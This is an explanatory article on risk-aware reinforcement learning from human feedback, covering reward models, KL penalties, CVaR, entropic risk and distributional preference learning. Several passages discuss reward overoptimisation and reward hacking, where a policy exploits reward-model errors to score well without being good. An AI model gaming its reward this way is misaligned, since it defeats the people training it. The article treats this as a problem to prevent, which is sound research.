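# Risk-aware reinforcement learning from human feedback

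## How RLHF uses one reward score, and what a distribution adds

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains a language model to give responses people prefer. Developers ask people to compare responses, use the comparisons to train a second model that scores responses, and then train the language model to score higher. Usually, each response gets one reward score, and training maximises the average score. Risk-aware RLHF replaces the single score with a reward distribution, a set of possible rewards with a probability for each, and trains the language model to raise the lower part of that distribution, such as a low quantile or the average of the worst cases.

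### From human comparisons to a trained policy

The standard RLHF pipeline has three stages. Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022) used it in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* to turn GPT-3, an early OpenAI language model, into InstructGPT. The first stage was supervised fine-tuning, in which about 40 contractors wrote example responses and the researchers trained GPT-3 to imitate them on about 13,000 prompts.

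Imitation is limited because good examples are expensive and qualities such as tone or harmlessness rarely have a single correct form. People often find it much easier to choose between two responses than to write an ideal one. In the second stage, therefore, the contractors ranked between four and nine responses to each prompt. A ranking of nine responses contains 36 pairwise comparisons. The researchers used these comparisons to train a reward model, which scores a response to a given prompt. They built it from the supervised model by replacing the final layer, which predicts words, with one that outputs a single number.

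The Bradley–Terry model, a statistical model of paired contests from 1952, connects the comparisons to the scores. Let x be the prompt, y⁺ the response the annotator preferred, y⁻ the other response, and r(x, y) the reward. The model assumes that

P(y⁺ preferred to y⁻) = σ(r(x, y⁺) − r(x, y⁻)), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z)).

The function σ turns any difference into a probability. Equal rewards give 50%, a lead of one point gives 73% and a lead of two points gives 88%. Training adjusts the reward model to make the recorded choices as probable as possible, which amounts to minimising the loss

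−log σ(r(x, y⁺) − r(x, y⁻)),

averaged over all pairs. If the reward model puts the preferred response two points ahead, the pair contributes a loss of 0.13. If it puts that response two points behind, the loss is 2.13.

The formula uses only the difference between two rewards. Liu, Shi and Sun (2026) conclude in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, a survey for statisticians, that pairwise data can therefore identify only reward differences. A score of 3 has no meaning on its own, and developers set the zero point by convention. Ouyang and colleagues, for example, shifted their scores so that the contractors' own demonstrations averaged zero. Because annotators compare responses to the same prompt, their choices also do not determine how a score on one prompt relates to a score on another. A description of a reward as "low" therefore needs to state what the reward is being compared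 with.

In the third stage the language model itself changes. Researchers call the model in training the policy, written π, because it assigns a probability to every possible response to a prompt. The policy samples a response, the reward model scores it, and a reinforcement learning algorithm makes high-scoring responses more likely. A common choice of algorithm is proximal policy optimisation (PPO), which limits how far each update can move the policy. The objective is to maximise

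E[r(x, y)] − β · KL(π ‖ π_ref),

where the expectation E runs over prompts and over the responses that the policy samples. The second term is the KL penalty. It compares the policy with a reference policy π_ref, usually the model from the first stage, and equals β times the average of log(π(y|x) / π_ref(y|x)) over the policy's own responses. If the policy gives some response ten times as often as the reference policy does, that response carries a charge of about 2.3β.

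The coefficient β has a large effect on the policy that maximises this objective. Under that policy, the probability of each response is its reference probability multiplied by exp(r/β), rescaled so that the probabilities sum to one. If two responses are equally likely under the reference policy and their rewards differ by one point, the best policy gives the higher-scoring response about 2.7 times as often as the other when β = 1, and about 22,000 times as often when β = 0.1.

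*Learning to summarize from human feedback* (Stiennon, Ouyang et al., 2020) gives two reasons for the KL penalty. It discourages the policy from collapsing onto one type of response, and it keeps responses similar to those the reward model was trained on. The second reason matters because the reward model is only a proxy for human judgement, and optimising hard against it can lead the policy to responses that score well without being good. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes this problem, reward overoptimisation, as training in which the learned reward keeps rising while true preference levels off or falls.

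The KL penalty is a rather blunt safeguard because it penalizes a given departure from the reference policy equally, whether or not the reward model is reliable there.

The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) treats RLHF as one part of a wider family called preference fine-tuning. Some methods in this family do without a separate reward model. The best known is direct preference optimisation (DPO), which updates the policy directly from the comparisons. DPO still relies on one number per response. This reward is implicit in the ratio between the probabilities that the policy and the reference policy assign to the response, and the same Bradley–Terry formula links it to the comparisons.

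### Two responses with the same average

Suppose a user asks how to lose weight quickly, and ten people rate two responses from 0 to 10. Response A recommends smaller meals and regular exercise. Everyone finds it adequate and gives it 7. Response B recommends a strict fasting plan. Seven people love it and give it 10, while three consider it harmful and give it 0. Both responses average 7, so a reward model trained to predict the average rating will score them equally, and the objective above will not distinguish between them. *Quantile Regression for Distributional Reward Models in RLHF* (Dorka, 2024) uses a very similar example to argue that a single score can lead a language model to produce responses of mixed quality.

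Most reward models learn from comparisons, though, which makes the problem worse here. If the ten people say only which response they prefer, seven choose B. A Bradley–Terry model that fits those choices exactly puts B ahead by log(7/3), or about 0.85 points. The three people who saw a danger count the same as three people with a mild preference for A.

Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, proved a general version of this. They studied hidden context, meaning anything that shapes a human judgement but is not shown to the reward model, such as who the annotator is. Under hidden context, standard preference learning ranks responses by their Borda count, the average probability that a response beats the alternatives. That ranking can differ from the ranking by average utility. They also proved that no deterministic method can always recover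 the ranking by average utility from such comparisons, even with unlimited data. The common description of RLHF as "averaging" over people is therefore only loosely true for a reward model trained on comparisons.

Siththaranjan and colleagues give the example of an assistant for US college applicants. Most of its users come from high-income families and would rather not read about the Pell Grant, an aid programme for low-income students. Training on the users' feedback makes the assistant mention the grant less often, which spares most users a small inconvenience but seriously harms a minority. Giving more weight to strong preferences would correct this case, but they warn that catering to whoever has the most extreme preferences could also be dangerous.

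A reward distribution includes information that is lost in the average. For the weight-loss question, it gives response A a 100% chance of a reward of 7, and response B a 70% chance of 10 and a 30% chance of 0. A scoring rule that gives enough extra weight to low rewards will rank A above B.

### What the distribution can range over

Rewards can vary because people rate responses differently, because limited data supports many reward models, and because the policy might sample many different responses. The pipeline uses only one reward model, and its objective averages over all the responses that the policy might sample. Each source of variation can supply a reward distribution that addresses a different concern.

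The fasting plan illustrates how ratings can vary between people, but they can also vary between criteria. The AI company Anthropic released a dataset in which some comparisons record which response was more helpful and others which was more harmless. Once developers pool the two sets, the criterion behind each comparison becomes hidden context, and a detailed answer to a dangerous request may rate high on one criterion and low on the other. A penalty on this spread is meant to stop training from favouring contested or harmful responses that have a good average. Differences between annotators are common. The contractors who labelled InstructGPT's training data agreed with each other about 73% of the time, although some of the disagreement must come from close calls and carelessness.

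Uncertainty about the reward model is a separate matter. Five reward models trained on the same comparisons from different random starting points might score a page of impressive but irrelevant citations 8, 8, 7, 2 and 1. They disagree because the page is unlike anything in the training data, and the comparisons do not determine how to score it. *A Unifying Lens on Reward Uncertainty in RLHF* (Hahami, Zimmermann and colleagues, 2026) represents this uncertainty by treating the reward as a random variable, and lowers the reward where the reward model is uncertain. The aim is to prevent the exploitation of reward-model errors, in which training drives the policy towards responses that happen to receive too high a score.

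The remaining distribution comes from the policy's own randomness. Suppose a user asks for the safe dose of a common painkiller, and the policy, sampled 100 times, gives the correct dose 98 times and ten times that dose twice. Pharmacists would all agree about every response, and the reward model scores them properly, with 8 for a correct answer and 0 for a dangerous one. The average reward is still 7.84 despite the two dangerous answers. *Risk-Conditioned Fine-Tuning of Large Language Models* (2026) describes a form of risk-averse RLHF that addresses this by maximising the average reward over the worst fraction of responses to each prompt, a quantity called conditional value at risk (CVaR). *Reducing the Probability of Undesirable Outputs in Language Models Using Probabilistic Inference* (2025) also addresses this low-reward tail, with the aim of preventing rare but very bad outputs.

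### Disagreement and model uncertainty

Disagreement and model uncertainty are easy to confuse because both appear as a spread of scores for the same response. Disagreement arises when people or criteria judge the response differently, while model uncertainty arises when limited data leaves several reward models plausible. Statisticians use the broader terms aleatoric uncertainty, for randomness that more data cannot remove, and epistemic uncertainty, for a lack of knowledge.

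Collecting more data from the same population would help distinguish the two cases. If a thousand more people rated the fasting plan, developers would know more precisely what share of people consider it harmful, but that share would not shrink. Siththaranjan and colleagues likewise note that their method need not converge on a single value for each response, even with infinite data. By contrast, a thousand ratings of responses like the page of citations would probably bring the five reward models into agreement.

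A single prediction can hide whether people disagree or the data is too limited to show what they prefer. Suppose the predicted chance that one response beats another is 50%. Every plausible reward model might predict 50% because people are evenly split. Alternatively, half of the plausible models might predict 95% and the other half 5%, because people largely agree but the data doesn't yet show which response they prefer. *RewardUQ* (2026), a framework for comparing uncertainty-aware reward models, gives the standard decomposition of the outcome's total variance into the variance of the predictions across models plus the average variance within each model. The total is 0.25 in both cases. All of it lies within the models when people are evenly split, but about 0.20 lies between models in the second case, which is the only one where more comparisons would help.

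When annotators split evenly, developers must decide whose judgement the score should represent. Liu and colleagues list an average utility, a subgroup's utility, a personalised utility and a robust aggregate as candidates, and consider this choice the central statistical challenge. One common model of annotators avoids the choice by assuming that everyone has the same underlying reward. It gives each person a reliability parameter that multiplies the reward difference in the Bradley–Terry formula, so less reliable annotators choose more randomly. This can represent carelessness, but it describes people with different values poorly.

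The way developers build a reward distribution largely determines what its spread represents. A common way to estimate model uncertainty is to train several reward models separately, known as an ensemble. *From Passive Metric to Active Signal* (2026), a survey, adds Bayesian reward models, which learn a distribution over the model's weights. It contrasts them with reward models that predict a variance for each response, and interprets that variance as ambiguity in the human data. These interpretations depend on assumptions about where the randomness lies. *RewardUQ* explains that the ordinary Bradley–Terry model treats the reward as a fixed function and places all the randomness in the annotator's choice, so any spread in the reward must be model uncertainty. Other researchers add noise to the reward itself and can then interpret some of the spread as disagreement among annotators, even with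 the same comparisons. Researchers also often use "disagreement" to describe differences between the members of an ensemble, when they mean model uncertainty.

### Why a remedy for one risk may not help with another

A paper on "risk-aware" or "pessimistic" RLHF may therefore concern any of these distributions. The examples above differ in where the spread appears.

| Case | Spread between people | Spread between reward models | Spread between sampled responses |
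|---|---|---|---|
| Fasting plan, rated by many people and given every time | Wide | Narrow | Narrow |
| Page of irrelevant citations, given every time | Narrow | Wide | Narrow |
| Occasional tenfold dose | Narrow | Narrow | Wide |

The models in an ensemble trained on plenty of ratings would give the fasting plan similar scores, so a penalty on model uncertainty would barely lower its reward. If readers all found the citations useless, a penalty on disagreement between readers would do little about them. Neither penalty would help much with the painkiller, because people and reward models already give the dangerous answer a low score. The problem there is that the policy still sometimes produces it.

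Published work can blur the distinction between epistemic and aleatoric uncertainty. Hahami and colleagues present their formula as usable with any distributional reward model, including Dorka's. But they also require the variance to track epistemic uncertainty, and Dorka states that his model captures aleatoric uncertainty. With Dorka's distribution, the formula would lower the scores of contested responses, which may well be desirable, but it would give no particular protection against a response that the reward model confidently overrates.

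Singha (2026), in *Uncertainty-Aware Reward Discounting for Mitigating Reward Hacking*, argues that existing methods handle annotator variability and model uncertainty separately, and combines an estimate of each into a single discount on the reward. The combined discount covers more cases, but developers can no longer tell from a low score whether they should collect more comparisons or decide between people who disagree.

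## Turning a reward distribution into a pessimistic score

The RLHF objective takes only one number per response, so developers need a rule that reduces a reward distribution to a single score, whatever the distribution's spread represents. This rule is called a risk measure, and a risk-averse one normally gives a pessimistic score, at or below the mean. Most risk measures come from finance and insurance, where a large number usually means a large loss. For rewards the signs flip, so a higher score is better.

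Two new responses show how the main risk measures differ. Response A always earns a reward of 6. Response B earns 8 with probability 0.9 and −4 with probability 0.1, which gives it a mean of 6.8 and a variance of 12.96. Ordinary RLHF favours B because its mean is higher. The arithmetic is the same whether the 10% represents annotators who object to B or reward models that give it a low score.

### Quantiles and CVaR

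The quantile at level τ is the smallest r such that the probability of a reward of at most r is at least τ. B has a 10% chance of a reward of −4, so its 0.05-quantile is −4 and A scores much higher. At level 0.2, B's quantile rises to 8, because 10% is less than the required 20%. B then scores above its own mean, since the bad case no longer affects its score.

The quantile also doesn't reflect how low the rewards below it are. If B's low reward were −400 instead of −4, its 0.2-quantile would still be 8. Föllmer and Weber (2015), in *The Axiomatic Approach to Risk Measures for Capital Determination*, warn that considerable risks can go undetected beyond the threshold.

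CVaR at level α is the average reward over the worst fraction α of outcomes. B's worst 20% consists of the 10% chance of −4 and another 10% at 8, so its CVaR at 0.2 is 2. If the low reward were −400 instead of −4, it would be −196. For any α of at least 0.1, B's CVaR is 8 − 1.2/α, which changes smoothly with α and falls below A's 6 when α is less than 0.6. Improving outcomes outside the worst fraction does not raise CVaR.

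Papers often describe CVaR as the expected reward given that the reward is at or below the α-quantile, and *Risk-Conditioned Fine-Tuning of Large Language Models* defines it this way. The description is exact for continuous distributions but fails for B. All of B's rewards are at or below its 0.2-quantile of 8, so this definition would average all of them and give 6.8. Distributions built from a few reward models or votes have similar jumps in cumulative probability.

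A formula from Rockafellar and Uryasev (1999), in *Optimization of Conditional Value-at-Risk*, avoids the problem. Written for rewards, it is

CVaR_α = max over η of { η − E[(η − r)₊] / α },

where (z)₊ equals z when z is positive and 0 otherwise. The number η is a trial threshold. The formula starts from η and subtracts the average shortfall below it, scaled up by 1/α. Raising η by a small amount gains that amount, but it also increases the charge by the same amount times P(r < η)/α. Raising η therefore pays as long as less than a fraction α of the probability lies below it, and the best η is the α-quantile. For B with α = 0.2, the expression equals −2 at η = 0, rises to 2 at η = 8, and falls to −6 at η = 10. The maximum is 2, as before.

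Rockafellar and Uryasev proved the result for distributions without jumps, and Föllmer and Weber state it more generally. It is useful in practice because it doesn't require finding the quantile first. Policy-gradient methods for CVaR can replace the expectation with a sample average and treat η as one more quantity to optimise.

### Variance penalties, exponential utility and the worst case

The variance penalty subtracts λ times the variance from the mean. With λ = 0.05, B scores 6.15 and still beats A. Any λ above about 0.062 reverses the order.

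This score penalizes deviations above the mean as heavily as deviations below it. Suppose a third response, C, earns 5.6 with probability 0.9 and 17.6 with probability 0.1. It has the same mean and variance as B, so the two tie for every λ, even though C never earns much less than A and sometimes earns far more. The score can also rank a response below A even if that response never earns less than A. For example, a response that earns 6 with probability 0.9 and 26 with probability 0.1 has a mean of 8 and a variance of 36. With λ = 0.1 it scores 4.4, below A's guaranteed 6.

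Exponential utility replaces each reward r with −exp(−k r) and then takes the expectation. The curve is steep at low rewards and nearly flat at high ones, and a larger k means more risk aversion. With k = 0.1, A has an expected utility of −0.549 and B has −0.554, so A ranks slightly higher.

These utilities are hard to interpret because they are not in units of reward. Entropic risk converts them back by asking which certain reward would have the same utility. The answer, known as the certainty equivalent, is

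−(1/k) log E[exp(−k r)].

With k = 0.1, B is equivalent to a guaranteed reward of 5.91, slightly below A's 6. C, with its upward spread, is equivalent to 6.32. Entropic risk ranks A above B for any k above about 0.092.

The entropic score approaches the mean as k approaches zero, and the lowest reward with nonzero probability as k grows. For large k, it is roughly that lowest reward plus log(1/p)/k, where p is the probability of that reward. With k = 2, B scores −4 + 1.15 = −2.85.

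Scoring B by its worst case alone gives −4. The score would still be −4 if the chance of the bad outcome were one in a million, because this measure ignores probabilities. It also requires a lowest possible reward, so it works with an ensemble but not with a normal distribution, which has no lower bound.

For some distributions, the choice of measure hardly matters. Rockafellar and Uryasev showed that when losses are normally distributed and portfolios have the same mean, minimising the quantile, CVaR or variance selects the same portfolio, because all three then depend only on the standard deviation. The measures can rank options differently when distributions are lopsided, like B's, with a small chance of a much worse outcome than usual. These are the distributions that motivate risk-aware training.

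### Coherence

In 1999 Artzner, Delbaen, Eber and Heath proposed a set of properties that a risk measure should have, and called a measure coherent if it has all of them. Föllmer and Weber survey the theory that followed. For rewards, the properties are:

- Monotonicity. If one reward is at least as high as another in every case, its score is at least as high.
- Translation invariance. Adding a constant to every reward adds the same constant to the score.
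- Positive homogeneity. Doubling every reward doubles the score, and likewise for any other positive factor.
- Superadditivity. The score of a sum of two rewards is at least the sum of their scores. In finance, this means that pooling two positions does not create extra risk.

The mean, CVaR and the worst case have all four properties, but the quantile lacks superadditivity. Suppose a response's total reward is the sum of a helpfulness part and a safety part. Each part is 0 except for a 4% chance of −10, and the two failures never occur together. The 0.05-quantile of each part is 0, so a developer who scored the parts separately would see no risk in either. But the total has an 8% chance of −10, so its 0.05-quantile is −10.

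The variance penalty is not monotone, as the example of the response worth 6 or 26 shows. Exponential utility is not translation-invariant, which is awkward because comparisons do not determine where zero lies on the reward scale. Entropic risk is translation-invariant. According to Föllmer and Weber, a result of Bruno de Finetti implies that entropic risk and the mean are the only certainty equivalents that are also monotone and translation-invariant.

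Entropic risk is still not coherent, because it lacks positive homogeneity. It is a convex risk measure, a wider class that keeps monotonicity and translation invariance and otherwise requires only that a weighted average of two rewards score at least as high as the same weighted average of their scores. Föllmer and Weber doubt that positive homogeneity is desirable in finance, since it implies that an acceptable position stays acceptable however large it grows.

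In RLHF the more immediate consequence is that k depends on the units of the reward. With k = 0.05, B scores 6.42 and beats A. If developers double every reward and leave k alone, A scores 12 and B about 11.83, so the order reverses even though the responses are the same. Rescaling a reward model therefore requires rescaling k in the opposite direction, while the level α of CVaR can stay the same.

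| Risk measure | Score of B (A scores 6 unless stated) | What it ignores | Coherent? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean | 6.80 | All spread | Yes |
| Quantile, τ = 0.05 | −4 | How far rewards fall below the quantile | No |
| Quantile, τ = 0.2 | 8 | How far rewards fall below the quantile | No |
| CVaR, α = 0.2 | 2 | Rewards outside the worst 20% | Yes |
| Variance penalty, λ = 0.05 | 6.15 | Whether the spread lies above or below the mean | No |
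| Exponential utility, k = 0.1 | −0.554 (A: −0.549) | No part of the distribution, but its value depends on the zero point | No |
| Entropic risk, k = 0.1 | 5.91 | No part of the distribution, but the ranking depends on the reward scale | No |
| Worst case | −4 | Probabilities | Yes |

### Entropic risk as a contest with an adversary

Hahami and colleagues offer a reason to choose entropic risk in RLHF, and they show how it relates to several simpler rules. They begin with a reward distribution p for one response and imagine an adversary who can replace it with another distribution Q. The adversary wants the average reward to be low but pays a cost of β times the KL divergence of Q from p. The pessimistic score is the lowest total the adversary can reach:

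min over Q of { E_Q[r] + β · KL(Q ‖ p) }.

Hahami and colleagues solve this with a Lagrange multiplier, but a substitution gives the same answer more quickly. Define a tilted distribution Q* that multiplies the probability of each reward by exp(−r/β) and then divides by C = E_p[exp(−r/β)], so that the probabilities sum to one. Taking logarithms and rearranging gives

r = −β log(Q*(r)/p(r)) − β log C.

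Putting this expression for r into the adversary's total turns it into

β · KL(Q ‖ Q*) − β log C.

A KL divergence is never negative, and it is zero only when the two distributions are the same. The adversary therefore chooses Q*, and the score is

−β log E_p[exp(−r/β)],

which is entropic risk with k = 1/β.

For B with β = 10, the adversary raises the probability of −4 from 0.10 to about 0.27, which lowers the average reward from 6.8 to 4.77. Adding the penalty of 1.15 for this change gives about 5.91, the entropic score for k = 0.1.

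The mathematics is older than RLHF. Föllmer and Weber define entropic risk through the same kind of penalised worst case, and they describe CVaR in similar terms. CVaR's adversary faces no penalty but cannot multiply any outcome's probability by more than 1/α. With α = 0.2 the limit is a factor of five, so the chance of −4 can rise from 0.1 to 0.5, and the average falls to 2. An adversary with no penalty and no limit produces the worst case. Hahami and colleagues add the link between this mathematics and the rules that researchers already use for combining several reward models.

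Taking the mean of the models corresponds to a very large β. Any change to p then costs too much, so the adversary leaves it alone. Taking the minimum corresponds to β close to zero, when the adversary can shift all the probability to the lowest score almost for free. The variance penalty comes from expanding the entropic score in powers of 1/β:

μ − σ²/(2β) + κ₃/(6β²) − …

Here μ is the mean, σ² is the variance, and κ₃ is the average cubed deviation from the mean, which is negative when the long tail is on the low side. For a normal distribution every term after the variance is zero, so entropic risk is exactly a variance penalty with λ = 1/(2β).

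For other distributions the penalty is an approximation, and the error can change which option ranks higher. With β = 10, the approximation gives B a score of about 6.15, which puts it above A, but B's exact score is 5.91, which puts it below A. Most of the gap comes from leaving out the next term, which depends on κ₃. B's κ₃ is about −124, and including the term lowers the approximation to 5.94.

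The approximation gets much worse as β falls. With β = 0.5, or k = 2, it gives B a score of about −6.2, although B's reward is never below −4. The exact entropic score can't fall that low, because the adversary can only average over rewards with nonzero probability under p, and must then add a penalty to that average. Hahami and colleagues point out the same failure in an example with ten reward models, eight of which score a response highly and two of which score it badly.

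They nevertheless recommend μ − σ²/(2β) as the default, and present the KL coefficient as setting the penalty automatically. Their argument for this penalty strength is weaker than their argument for the formula's shape. β controls how far the policy may move from the reference policy in the RLHF objective, and how far the reward distribution may move from p in the adversary's problem. Hahami and colleagues acknowledge that these roles are distinct and that the two coefficients need not be equal, but set them equal for simplicity. They also allow the adversary's coefficient to be cβ, where c is a free choice. λ then becomes 1/(2cβ), and developers again have to decide how pessimistic to be.

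The decision to be pessimistic at all is also an assumption. Hahami and colleagues derive a second score from a Bayesian view of RLHF, in which uncertainty raises the reward. It treats the reference policy as a prior over responses and introduces a yes-or-no event, "this response is optimal", with probability exp(r/β). Rewards are first shifted so that the highest possible one is zero, which keeps the probability at or below one. When r is uncertain, averaging over it gives E[exp(r/β)]. Bayes' rule then multiplies the reference probability of each response by this quantity. The standard solution of the RLHF objective multiplies it by exp(reward/β), so matching the two gives a reward of

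β log E[exp(r/β)],

which is never below the mean. With β = 10, B scores about 7.28 on this optimistic branch, against 6.8 for the mean and 5.91 for the pessimistic branch. The optimism arises because exponentiating gives extra weight to the chance that the reward is high.

If policy optimization will exploit errors in the reward model, the optimistic score makes the problem worse because it gives a bonus to responses that some reward models overrate. Assuming an adversary is a way to account for this risk, but uncertainty alone does not imply an adversary.

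### Estimating the score from a few samples

Developers rarely know the reward distribution exactly. They may instead treat the scores of five reward models as draws from it. If the 10% chance of −4 in B's distribution represents doubt about the reward model, and the draws are independent, the probability that none of the five is −4 is 0.9⁵, or about 59%. In that case all five models score B at 8, and the pessimistic score is also 8 whichever risk measure is used, because the bad case is missing from the sample.

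The natural estimate of an entropic score replaces the expectation inside the logarithm with a sample average. Hahami and colleagues note that this estimate is biased towards higher scores because the logarithm is concave. The bias disappears with enough draws but can be large for small samples. With k = 2, the average estimate for B from five draws is about 3.4, while the true score is −2.85. Even with k = 0.1, the average estimate is about 6.20, which is above A's score of 6, while B's true score is 5.91.

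When k is large, even several hundred samples can be too few to estimate entropic risk accurately. In *Mitigating optimistic bias in entropic risk estimation and optimization*, Sadana, Delage and Georghiou (2024) ran 10,000 simulations of insurers who estimate entropic risk from 50, 100, 200 or 500 past losses. The more risk-averse insurers significantly underestimated their risk even with 500 losses. The exponential puts most of the weight on rare, extreme losses, so the estimate drops sharply if the sample misses a few of them.

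Sadana and colleagues correct the estimate by fitting a distribution to the data, simulating new samples from it and measuring how far the usual estimate falls short. Resampling the original data is not enough, because the resamples also lack the extreme cases missing from that data. In their experiments, a standard maximum-likelihood fit also left too much of the bias, and they got better results by fitting mixtures of normal distributions in ways designed to capture the tail. Even their smallest sample was ten times the size of a five-model ensemble, which offers very little evidence about the shape of a tail.

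The sample version of CVaR also tends to be too high, because it uses the η that gives the highest value on that sample. When α is small, it reduces to the sample minimum. With five draws, this happens at any α up to 0.2, because a single draw makes up the worst 20% of the sample.

The variance penalty avoids the bias from the logarithm, but its variance estimate is noisy. For normally distributed scores, Hahami and colleagues give the relative error of a variance estimated from K models as √(2/(K − 1)), which is about 71% for five models. Reducing it to 10% would take about 200 models. The error can be larger for lopsided distributions. For B, it is about 123% with five draws, because most samples have a variance of zero and most of the others have a variance of 28.8, which is too high.

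Hahami and colleagues still prefer the variance penalty for small ensembles, arguing that the higher terms in the expansion can be estimated even less reliably from five or ten models. For heavy-tailed distributions, where a single low score can dominate the entropic estimate, they suggest quantile-based measures such as CVaR. This is a reasonable compromise, but the variance penalty is stable because it assumes a distribution shape that the sample is too small to check.

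### Using exponential utility as the reward

A developer using exponential risk aversion can reward the policy with either the entropic score or the exponential utility itself. Dorka uses the utility, applying −exp(−k r) to each quantile that his reward model predicts for a response and taking the average as the reward.

Ranking individual responses by entropic score s or by exponential utility −exp(−k s) gives the same order, because the utility rises whenever s rises. The choice matters once training averages over the responses that a policy samples. If two policies have the same average entropic score, the one whose scores vary more from response to response has a lower average utility.

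The numbers from A and B also show what happens when the spread is in the policy instead of the rewards. Suppose the reward for every response is known. One policy always gives a response worth 6. Another gives a response worth 8 nine times in ten and a response worth −4 otherwise. Each response's entropic score equals its reward, so the policies average 6 and 6.8, and the more variable policy wins. Under exponential utility with k = 0.1, they average −0.549 and −0.554, and the steadier policy wins. Because no single response has an uncertain reward, exponential utility must be penalising only the variation across responses.

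This extra aversion may be welcome, since it discourages occasional terrible answers such as the tenfold painkiller dose. But an experiment that trains on exponential utility tests two aversions at once, one to spread within each response's reward distribution and one to spread across responses. If the trained policy produces fewer very bad responses, either aversion could be responsible.

With exponential utility, unlike entropic risk, the effective strength of the KL penalty also depends on the rewards' zero point. Adding 10 to every reward leaves the differences between entropic scores unchanged, but with k = 0.1 it shrinks the differences between exponential utilities to 37% of their former size, so the same β holds the policy closer to the reference policy. Scores for different prompts share no common zero point, so a prompt whose rewards happen to be lower will have larger differences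 in utility and more influence on training.

Averaging rewards before applying the exponential gives another objective. *Inference-Aware Meta-Alignment of LLMs via Non-Linear GRPO* (Takakura, Wachi and colleagues, 2026) studies policies that must do well on several criteria. One option is to average the policy's reward on each criterion and combine the averages with a "smooth minimum", which has the same form as entropic risk with the criteria in place of random outcomes. The averages are taken over responses produced by a further selection step, such as sampling several and keeping the best.

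Even without that step, the result depends on whether developers apply the risk measure before or after averaging across responses. Suppose one response gets 10 for helpfulness and 0 for harmlessness, a second gets 0 and 10, and a third gets 4 on both. If developers apply entropic risk to each response with k = 1 and equal weights, the two lopsided responses score about 0.7 and the third scores 4. If they first average each criterion across responses, a policy that alternates between the lopsided responses gets 5 on both criteria and scores 5, which beats a policy that always gives the third response, even though half of its answers are harmful. A developer who needs every answer to be acceptable should therefore score each response before averaging.

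Scoring each response first also keeps training simple, because the objective is then an average of fixed rewards, which an algorithm such as PPO can maximise without modification. A smooth minimum of averages is not linear in the policy's probabilities, so the reward for a response also depends on how likely the policy is to give other responses. Takakura and colleagues therefore replace the objective with a linear approximation at each training step. Without the selection step, this approximation amounts to a weighted sum of the criteria, with more weight on those the current policy satisfies least.

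## Penalising disagreement between people or criteria

A risk measure is computed from a distribution of rewards, but preference datasets rarely contain one. They usually record only which of two responses a person chose, without the hidden context behind the choice. Developers who want to penalise disagreement have to infer it from choices that look inconsistent, or collect ratings that show it more directly.

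### How an ordinary reward model settles disagreements

Siththaranjan and colleagues derive the Borda count ranking from the Bradley–Terry loss, assuming unlimited data in which annotators compare every pair of responses equally often. At the minimum of the loss, every response a satisfies

Σ σ(r(a) − r(c)) = Σ P(a preferred to c),

where both sums run over every response c, and comparing a response with itself counts as half a win. The left side is the number of wins that the reward model predicts for a, and the right side is the number that a actually gets. The left side rises with r(a), so a response with more actual wins must have a higher reward. Dividing the wins by the number of responses gives the Borda count.

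In one of their examples, 60% of people value response D at 10 and the rest value it at 0. For response E, 90% value it at 3 and the rest at 1, and everyone values response F at 2. The averages are 6, 2.8 and 2, and a majority prefers D to each of the others. But E beats F 90% of the time, which gives E a Borda count of 0.60 against 0.57 for D, so a Bradley–Terry reward model ranks E first. Without F in the data, D would rank first because it beats E 60% of the time. The order of two responses can therefore depend on which other responses the annotators compared.

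Borda count also ignores how strongly people feel. Siththaranjan and colleagues show that it amounts to replacing each person's reward for a response with its percentile among the alternatives and averaging the percentiles. The people who love D already rank it first, so its score would not change if they valued it at 1,000 instead of 10. This is why the low-income students in the Pell Grant example have so little influence.

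Borda count and average reward rank responses in the same order when rewards vary around their average in the same way for every response. The rankings can differ when some responses are more contested than others, which is the situation a penalty on disagreement is meant for.

Under Borda count, annotators can also have a reason to misreport their preferences, because marking down a strong rival helps the response they favour. This weakness is well known from the study of voting. A pessimistic score could make it worse by giving more weight to a small group's dislike.

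### Learning a spread from comparisons

Siththaranjan and colleagues designed distributional preference learning to recover some of the lost information. The reward model outputs a distribution for each response, meant to cover the rewards that different people or criteria would give it. Training still uses only comparisons, and adjusts the distributions so that a draw from the preferred response's distribution will probably exceed a draw from the other response's. Comparisons alone may not reveal the true spread.

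They built two versions. The mean-and-variance model gives each response a normal distribution with mean μ and standard deviation σ. If the annotator preferred a to b, the loss is

−log Φ((μ_a − μ_b) / √(σ_a² + σ_b²)),

where Φ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal distribution. Suppose a's mean is one point higher than b's. If both standard deviations are 0.5, the model predicts that a wins 92% of the time. If a's standard deviation is 2, the prediction drops to 69%. Inconsistent choices can therefore pull two means together or push a standard deviation up. A larger standard deviation fits better when a response loses to weak alternatives and beats strong ones more often than its mean would suggest.

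The categorical model instead gives each response a probability for each of ten evenly spaced rewards, u₁ to u₁₀, between 0 and 1. Its loss is

−log Σᵢ Σⱼ p_a(uᵢ) p_b(uⱼ) wᵢⱼ,

where wᵢⱼ is 1 if uᵢ is greater than uⱼ, ½ if they are equal and 0 otherwise. The double sum is the probability that a draw for a beats a draw for b. Unlike a normal distribution, this one can represent two separate camps. If a has a 70% chance of 1 and a 30% chance of 0, and b certainly lies in between, a wins with probability 0.7. To stabilise training, Siththaranjan and colleagues added a small bonus for spreading probability over the ten values, so some of the learned spread comes from the training method and not from the annotators.

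They first tested the method on artificial data, where they knew which alternatives were contested. Each alternative was a number between 0 and 1. Below 0.8, its value was the same in every judgement. Above 0.8, half of the judgements were based on a value of twice the number and the other half on a value of zero. The method correctly learned wide distributions above 0.8.

For a whole dataset, they summarise the spread with a version of the r² statistic from regression:

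r² = Var(μ) / (Var(μ) + E[σ²]),

where the variance and the expectation run over responses. A value near 1 means that rewards differ mainly from one response to another. A low value means that much of the variation lies within the distributions of single responses, and they interpret 1 − r² as the share of variance that comes from hidden context.

### A test with helpful and harmless labels

Siththaranjan and colleagues ran a test on real text using Anthropic's helpful and harmless comparisons, which they first had to modify. The prompts in the harmlessness part mostly invite harmful answers, while those in the helpfulness part are mostly ordinary requests. The criterion was therefore hardly hidden, because reward models trained on the pooled data could identify it from the prompt. To hide it better, the researchers had GPT-3.5, an OpenAI language model, relabel a random half of the data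 by the opposite criterion. When GPT-3.5 used the same criterion as the original annotators, its labels matched theirs 63% of the time. The conflict in the test data is therefore stronger than in the original and partly artificial.

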